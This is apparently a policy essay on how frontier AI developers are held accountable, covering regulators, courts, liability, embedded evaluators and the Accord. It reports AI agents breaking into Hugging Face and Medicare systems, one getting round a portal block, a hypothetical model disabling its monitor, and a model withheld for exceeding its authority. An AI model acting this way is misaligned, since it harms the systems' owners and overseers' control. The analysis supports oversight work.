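Both companies nevertheless stopped some of their work later that year, after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said the same month that it had suspended outside cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*).

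On 28 September OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It gave up less readily than earlier models when a task became difficult, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within scope. This decision is the best evidence of restraint, because OpenAI held back a product that was better in a way customers would notice.

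It is harder to tell why the companies stopped. They acted after embarrassing disclosures, while politicians were discussing new rules, and OpenAI announced the withheld model the day before a meeting at the White House. Fear of regulation could explain the timing as well as conscience could. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had also signed a petition for slower development. Accountability depends less on the motive than on who could check the decision. OpenAI alone would decide when it was "confident", and it published no test that the new safeguards had to pass.

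In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, two of whom had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they addressed the Safety and Security Committee directly and denied leaking information to the press. They said that two of them had dealt with outside organisations as part of their jobs and that the third had opened an executive's email by accident. Their letter is one side of a dispute, and a company may have good reason to dismiss staff who mishandle secrets. But they also said that colleagues no longer knew what they were allowed to discuss and had become afraid to speak. If so, this weakens every level above the staff, because the chief executive and the committee can act only on dangers that somebody reports.

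### Outside evaluators with desks and laptops

An evaluator who works inside the company depends less on such reports. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that developers admit independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and Altman promised to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for such access. Outsiders used to test a finished model shortly before release, but some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the company trains the model or uses it internally.

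Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work at the company. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the six researchers have company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic gave up the right to block the team's reports. It may ask them to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data or details of a model's architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

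A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but gave them less freedom. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. If they are contacted by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

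The terms for publication differ too. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as explaining that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. He is right on both counts. The right to disclose a refusal is valuable, but an evaluator who must ask the company to confirm what its employees said does not have an employee's access.

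The embedded evaluators also differ in how independent they are. Anthropic's first was the consultancy Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four evaluators, studies the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which may make the models safer but is closer to consulting than to auditing.

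Anthropic compares its arrangement with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of experience. He said six people would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. A larger difference is that a bank examiner works for a regulator that can punish the bank. If Apollo found that OpenAI's training encouraged models to deceive their developers, it could publish the finding but not stop the training or summon the directors.

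### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 would bring such findings to company directors. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump, as did OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The single page commits each company to four layers of checks:

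- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and ensures that staff fix any faults;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and the auditors and ensures that problems are put right.

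This design is sensible because the auditors' reports would reach directors without passing through the chief executive. But the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", is not legally enforceable. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, so each company chooses who will examine it and how. The committee's independence would also vary between companies; at Meta, its members would owe their seats to Zuckerberg's votes.

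By early December the clearest results were the evaluators' agreements, which both OpenAI and Anthropic linked to the Accord. On 3 December officials met the companies and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. They were to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. The government announced no penalty for missing these dates. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February, 120 days after Trump announced it, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

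Fifteen American companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden in 2023, and Apple joined them a year later, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The new Accord is more specific than those commitments about who inside a company should receive bad news. Its signatories accept that lawmakers may later turn its steps into law, according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Fan and Nguyen, in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, had already proposed a mandatory board committee on safety and security for AI start-ups. A legal duty to have the committee would at least prevent a company from abolishing it for reporting a problem.

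### Making executives personally answerable

None of these arrangements personally penalizes an executive for ignoring a warning. Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded a food supplement company and has invested in Anthropic and xAI, argues in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026) that such penalties are the missing part. He says that personal liability for his products kept him awake and made him look for dangers that were not on any checklist. AI executives, by contrast, can make billions from a decision while their companies pay any fine. He would punish only leaders who knowingly release a dangerous system, ignore their safety teams or deny them resources, or hide problems from regulators and the public.

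Britain's Senior Managers Regime shows how a law can attach duties to named people. It began with banks in 2016, after a financial crisis for which few bankers were personally penalised. Each bank must give regulators a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities, and the regulators must approve the manager in advance. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager, but only if they prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

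The closest precedent for AI is a failed computer project at the bank TSB. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' records to a new system, and many customers could not use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 one of the regulators also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not supervising a supplier properly. He had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready. An executive who relies on an AI developer's assurances might be in the same position.

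The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign a certification for each annual and quarterly report. They state that they know of nothing false in the report, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report can face up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the certification was wilful.

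Neither law has produced many punishments, and their effects are hard to measure. Most firms told a British regulator in 2020 that the regime had improved behaviour, but they had an incentive to say so. In 2025 the British government proposed to halve the regime's administrative burden. A jury in 2005 acquitted the first chief executive tried under the American certification rule, Richard Scrushy of the healthcare company HealthSouth. A 2014 review by John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan found that financial reporting seemed to have improved since the Act, but that researchers could not tell how much of the improvement the Act had caused.

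One objection to similar rules for AI is that companies would find a scapegoat. A developer could name its head of safety as the responsible person while the chief executive kept control of the budget and the release date. The head of safety would then be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for decisions she didn't control. A law could prevent this by assigning each duty to the person with the power to carry it out. The head of safety would answer for the quality of the tests, and the chief executive for releasing a model against her advice or refusing her the staff to test it.

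Personal liability may also encourage secrecy. If the law punishes only leaders who knew of a danger, a chief executive has a reason not to ask, and her lawyers may advise staff not to put concerns in writing. Tsetis instead expects leaders who face liability to want to hear of problems early. Which effect is stronger depends on what the law requires. The British duty to take reasonable steps removes much of the benefit of ignorance, because failing to ask can itself be the offence. Protecting employees who report problems and reducing penalties for companies that disclose them promptly would also discourage secrecy.

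Few people can run a frontier developer, and personal liability might drive some of them to a country or company where they faced less risk. But banks and listed companies still find executives, and the leaders of AI companies are paid well enough to bear some risk. Liability is more likely to deter safety staff, who earn far less from a release and could refuse a job that made them liable for it, which is a reason to confine liability to company leaders.

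A harder problem is that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable steps for a frontier model, whereas accountants know fairly well what a false report is. Certification could therefore come sooner than a British-style duty to take such steps. Before a release, the chief executive might have to sign a statement of which tests the company ran, which warnings staff raised and whether the board's safety committee received all of them. A chief executive can make that statement truthfully while experts still disagree about how safe a model has to be.

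## Regulators, courts and the power to sanction developers

A chief executive's signed statement provides little assurance unless someone outside the company can check it and impose a penalty if it is false. The European Commission, US states, the US federal government and the courts all have some power to do this. They differ in what they may ask, who judges the answer and what happens if it is unsatisfactory.

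Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion finds in testing that its new model sometimes disables the software that monitors it. The developer releases the model anyway and leaves the result out of its safety report.

### The European Commission

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

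The Commission's AI Office could begin by demanding the developer's test records under Article 91. If the records were not enough, Article 92 would let it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93 the Commission could ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in Europe or withdraw it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer in the example, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

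The Commission can also fine a company for giving it misleading information or refusing access. If the developer left the result of the hidden test out of its reply to the AI Office, the Commission could fine the developer for the omission without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

The Commission both investigates and decides the case, though it must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its defence. The developer can then appeal to the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. This procedure is fair but can be slow. In competition law, where the Commission has a similar double role, it opened an investigation into Google's shopping service in 2010, fined the company in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024. The Commission's strongest powers also concern a model's availability on the European market, so they are better suited to dealing with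 a dangerous release than a dangerous training run.

### Three American states

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a strict bill on frontier models, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A group of experts then advised the state on what to do instead. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, which became the basis of a new law, SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, legislators dropped the earlier bill's requirement that developers be able to shut their models down completely. They also dropped a plan to let the state's attorney general make detailed rules.

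SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks these rules or misleads the public about catastrophic risk. A court can then impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the developer in the example earns in about eleven minutes, but SB 53 gives nobody the power to halt the developer's model.

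Each company writes its own framework, which gives it a reason to be vague. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. To rule on the accusation, a court would first have to decide what OpenAI had promised.

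In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this design as a way to gather evidence. They argue that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules may entrench bad policy, while waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 therefore leaves companies to choose their methods and disclose the evidence for them, and relies on public bodies to check. They call the law a first step and want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that do AI research without people.

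This is a good argument for making companies disclose what they do, but the law is weaker on checking what they disclose. SB 53 gives no official a right to test a model, so California would probably learn of the hidden result only if an employee reported it.

New York and Illinois have followed California with laws of their own, and *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, October 2026) compares the three. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, to oversee developers. An earlier version would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor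 Kathy Hochul signed the act only after legislators agreed to remove the ban.

Illinois's SB 315 does more to verify companies' claims because it requires annual independent audits starting in 2028. An auditor who compared the developer's internal test records with its safety report could find the missing result without waiting for an employee to come forward. As of early December 2026, neither the European Commission nor California was publicly known to have fined a frontier developer under these laws.

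### The June 2026 export-control order

No federal law lets the US government halt a frontier model simply because it is dangerous. But in June 2026 the government took two models out of use under a power Congress had created to control exports.

On 12 June, shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Department of Commerce ordered it to block all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the order covered the company's own foreign employees and that the government's letter contained no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it disabled the models for everyone.

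Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Commerce had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

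The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

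Nobody outside the government could tell which of these accounts was right. Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Bloomberg published the letter four days after Commerce sent it. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that Commerce had cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, although the order covered foreign nationals from everywhere. The essay also doubted that letting someone use a model over the internet counts as exporting it, because the user never sees its code or weights. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was at least plausible, because the rules also cover information needed to develop controlled equipment, which a model's answers might contain.

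Commerce did not consult other departments. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the law did not require it to do so for this kind of letter (S&P Global, 2026). He said Commerce had based the order on its own evaluation of the risks, and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes such assessments. He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

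There was also no hearing and no judge. Congress has exempted export controls from the usual rules for challenging an agency's decisions in court, so a challenger has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. By then Anthropic was negotiating with Commerce, which soon allowed about 100 organisations to use Mythos again. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic began to restore access on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

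The order was quick and effective, and it may have been justified. But Commerce acted much like the developer that can switch off its model without having to explain why to anyone. It didn't have to answer questions about the order in public until a budget hearing after the order had ended. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that applied equally to everyone.

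The order also changed the government's voluntary arrangements with developers. A separate presidential order, also issued in June, invites companies to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau could limit the spread of their models. According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Altman objected to "the government picking the customers".

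### Who may halt a model under the federal drafts

Several proposals in Congress would replace improvised orders with a defined procedure. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, which the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office sets out what powers the bill would give to whom.

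The secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington, D.C. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

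Anthropic circulated its own draft bill among legislators in October. Its thresholds are almost the same, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. But the Department of Commerce could only ask a judge of one federal court in Washington to order a suspension, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend a model.

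| | Who decides | What they must find | When a judge is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Department of Commerce | Nothing that it had to prove to the company | Only if someone sues |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk, in writing for a final order | After the order, if the developer appeals |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk above the threshold | Before the model stops |

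Both proposals would have required Commerce to explain its order in June. The order would have failed both tests if Anthropic's account of the faults was right. Even if Sacks was right, Commerce would have had to link the faults to harm on the required scale.

The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* favours having a judge apply a clear-cut threshold, because officials could otherwise shut down models whose owners or opinions they dislike. The events of June give that concern some weight. But the thresholds set a minimum harm and no minimum probability, so they are less clear-cut than they seem. A model with a one in three chance of killing 60 people and one with a one in a thousand chance of killing a million might both qualify, or neither might. The judge or the secretary would have to decide whether each qualified, probably on evidence from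 the same few experts.

Requiring a judge's approval in advance need not cause a dangerous delay, since American courts can issue temporary orders within hours. But Commerce would need persuasive evidence at the start, when it may know least. The FRONTIER Act handles this better by allowing a short provisional order and making the government defend it afterwards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that Anthropic would be writing rules for itself. However, before Anthropic received the June order, its chief executive had called for a government power to block dangerous models.

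Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. The FRONTIER Act would expressly cover internal use.

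Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have drafted a bill based on a duty of care. Negotiators were considering whether the secretary of commerce should be able to ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would put the burden of explanation on the company from the start, so the developer in the example would have to explain why it was reasonable to release a model that switched off its own monitoring.

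None of these proposals had become law by early December. Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Thune will therefore lose control of the Senate's agenda, and any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January must be reintroduced. President Trump could veto any bill the new Congress passes. If every member voted, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress on which core ideas to include in legislation.

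The future of the state laws is also undecided. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. It was aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. In November Trahan published a revised outline that would override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte had not yet agreed to her changes. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that someone would then have to decide which state laws were "more protective". A weak federal law could thus remove existing forums, but none of the three states has the power to halt models, and a strong federal law could add it.

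### Liability without a guilty person

Regulators choose which cases to pursue. Liability lets the injured person start the case, often without having to show which employee was at fault.

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. According to a page on the same website, he could not claim after travelling, and the airline refused to pay. Before a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), finding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

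In *Moffatt*, the tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, so the case is not one of strict liability. But the tribunal did not try to identify a careless programmer or ask how the chatbot had produced its answer. Decisions of this small-claims tribunal do not bind other courts, but the case shows that the law can easily deal with a supposed responsibility gap when one company offers the service and the loss is small and obvious.

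A stricter rule will soon apply in Europe. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are strictly liable for harm from defective products. Suppose an AI heating controller learns to save energy by letting a house get very cold, and the pipes freeze and burst. The family must prove that the controller was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but the directive helps them in several ways:

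- If the family presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results, with protection for trade secrets.
- If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the controller was defective. It also does so if the controller broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
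- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect or its causal role is likely. The court then presumes it, and the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise.

The directive also addresses part of Matthias's argument about learning machines. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer that still controls the software cannot escape liability by showing that an update introduced the defect after sale. It may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although EU countries can restrict this defence.

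The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Moffatt or the baker who lost a catering contract. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in such cases, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with only financial losses must therefore rely on each country's own law.

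American courts have begun to hear claims against AI developers under older laws. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which makes chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son took his own life. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including claims that the app was defectively designed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT before his suicide, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI denies responsibility. Mark Walters, a radio host, lost his defamation case against OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist who received ChatGPT's false statement about him had not believed it.

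In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the largest known payment by an AI developer, to settle a copyright claim unrelated to safety. The claim was brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Copyright law let them claim a fixed range of damages for each book without proving their losses. Victims of a cyberattack by an AI agent have no similar way to claim damages. Two bills in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would give them a right to sue the developers and operators of agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

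Each forum is strong on some of the five conditions where another is weak. Regulators and courts usually attribute a decision only to the company, because they seldom need to name the person who made it.

| Condition | European Commission | State laws | June export order | Civil courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | To the developer | To the developer | To the developer, with no finding of fault | To whoever the claimant proves responsible |
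| Knowledge | Records, model access and source code on demand | Published plans and incident reports; audits in Illinois from 2028 | The government's own assessment, which it kept private | Evidence that a court orders the company to disclose |
| Power to intervene | Can restrict or withdraw a model in Europe | No power to halt a model | Ended access within hours | Can order changes, but usually after harm |
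| A forum that can question | Yes, with a hearing and an appeal | Attorney general, through a lawsuit | Private negotiation, with no hearing | Yes, unless the parties settle |
| Consequences | Up to 3 per cent of turnover | Up to $1 million per violation in California and $3 million in New York | 19 days of lost access | Compensation, from hundreds of dollars to over a billion |

### Regulators who depend on the companies

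All of these forums need people who understand frontier models, and most such people work for developers or may do so later. The field is small. Of the people who worked on the report *Trust but Verify*, for example, one writer has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but regulators may find it hard to be severe with a company that employs their former colleagues and may one day employ them.

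Access is also a problem. In June the government reportedly relied on a warning from Amazon, which had its own business interests. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee.

The usual proposal is to have independent evaluators check developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the government and give it access to unredacted records at any time. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic are not backed by a regulator of this kind.

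But the developer would choose the evaluator and pay it. Anthropic's draft would also let developers pay, provided the fee did not depend on the result. This protection is weak because an evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient even if its fee is fixed.

An experiment on pollution suggests a better way to choose, pay and check auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and many auditors falsely reported that dirty factories met the limits. Esther Duflo and colleagues arranged for some factories to receive a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid from a central fund and whose measurements others sometimes repeated. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports that these auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to state falsely that a factory met the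 limit, and that the factories they audited polluted less.

Regulators could assign and pay AI evaluators in the same way. Checking their work would be harder, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney's emissions again, while two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would at least have Congress's audit office report to it every year on whether evaluators were independent of the industry.

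### Harms larger than a company

A company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that its model causes a disaster costing $5 trillion. The expected harm is $50 billion a year, but the developer can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected loss is only $5 billion a year. A precaution that costs $10 billion a year and halves the chance of disaster would reduce the expected harm by $25 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss by only $2.5 billion. A developer that considered only its liability would not pay for the precaution, and if the disaster happened, victims would receive at most ten cents for each dollar lost.

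Compulsory insurance would help with smaller disasters. An insurer that may have to pay has a reason to inspect the developer and charge more for careless work, and victims could claim from a solvent company. American nuclear operators must insure each site for about $500 million and then contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. That would cover only about 0.3 per cent of a $5 trillion loss. Insurers are also wary of AI, and in late 2025 several large American ones asked regulators for permission to exclude it from ordinary business policies.

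Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes another remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would add punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes. In the example, $4.5 trillion of the harm is more than the developer could pay. If there were 10,000 lesser accidents for every disaster, a court could add $450 million to the damages in each, and the developer would pay for the risk while it still could. But nobody knows how often a minor AI accident might become a disaster, so any such ratio would be a guess. American courts also generally reserve punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct, so legislators would probably have to change the law.

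Licensing requires a developer to satisfy a regulator before it trains or releases a model, much as drug companies need permission to sell a new medicine. Because it doesn't rely on collecting money after a disaster, licensing is the best answer to harms that no company could pay for, but it also depends the most on the regulator's expertise. A regulator that understood models poorly might refuse safe ones or approve dangerous ones, and its confident approval could discourage others from checking them.

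Licensing would also give officials a power like the one Commerce used in June, and they could use it on every frontier model before its release. A licensing law could limit that power by borrowing from the FRONTIER Act's rules for emergency orders, which require written reasons, a hearing at which the government must prove its case, and court review.

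## How the OpenAI agent breaches of 2026 reached those who had to answer

Even a forum with strong powers can act only after it learns what happened and whose system did it. On 19 June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the prime minister's office found out 92 days later. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, made almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach public on 23 November, when she tabled them in parliament at a senator's request. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, sets out their contents by date.

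### From the breach to OpenAI's records

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. Then, between four and five in the morning Australian time, when it was still 18 June in California, it took both public and non-public data from Medicare's statistics portal. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agent chose to "scale the fence" after the portal blocked its access to some information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

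The harm was small. Researchers use the portal for aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. But nobody noticed the intrusion at the time. Services Australia, which runs Medicare and succeeded the department behind Robodebt, did not detect it. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened.

By then OpenAI was reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. It identified those agents on 20 July, so for the first 31 of the 54 days it had no particular reason to look for a breach. After that, it took at most 23 days to find this breach. The records existed all along, and OpenAI could have shortened the delay most by checking them while the agents were working.

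A test that scores only an agent's answers may even reward a break-in, because the agent returns the statistics it was sent to get. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, wants developers to test the methods agents use as well as their results, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026). The Institute of Health and Welfare, which had just turned the same agent away, also had a chance to help. But websites constantly turn away automated visitors, and to know whom to call, the institute would have needed something like the agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues propose.

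### From OpenAI's records to the prime minister

OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Australia. It first attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. It later said that it had wanted to give each agency a detailed account after completing its investigation, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

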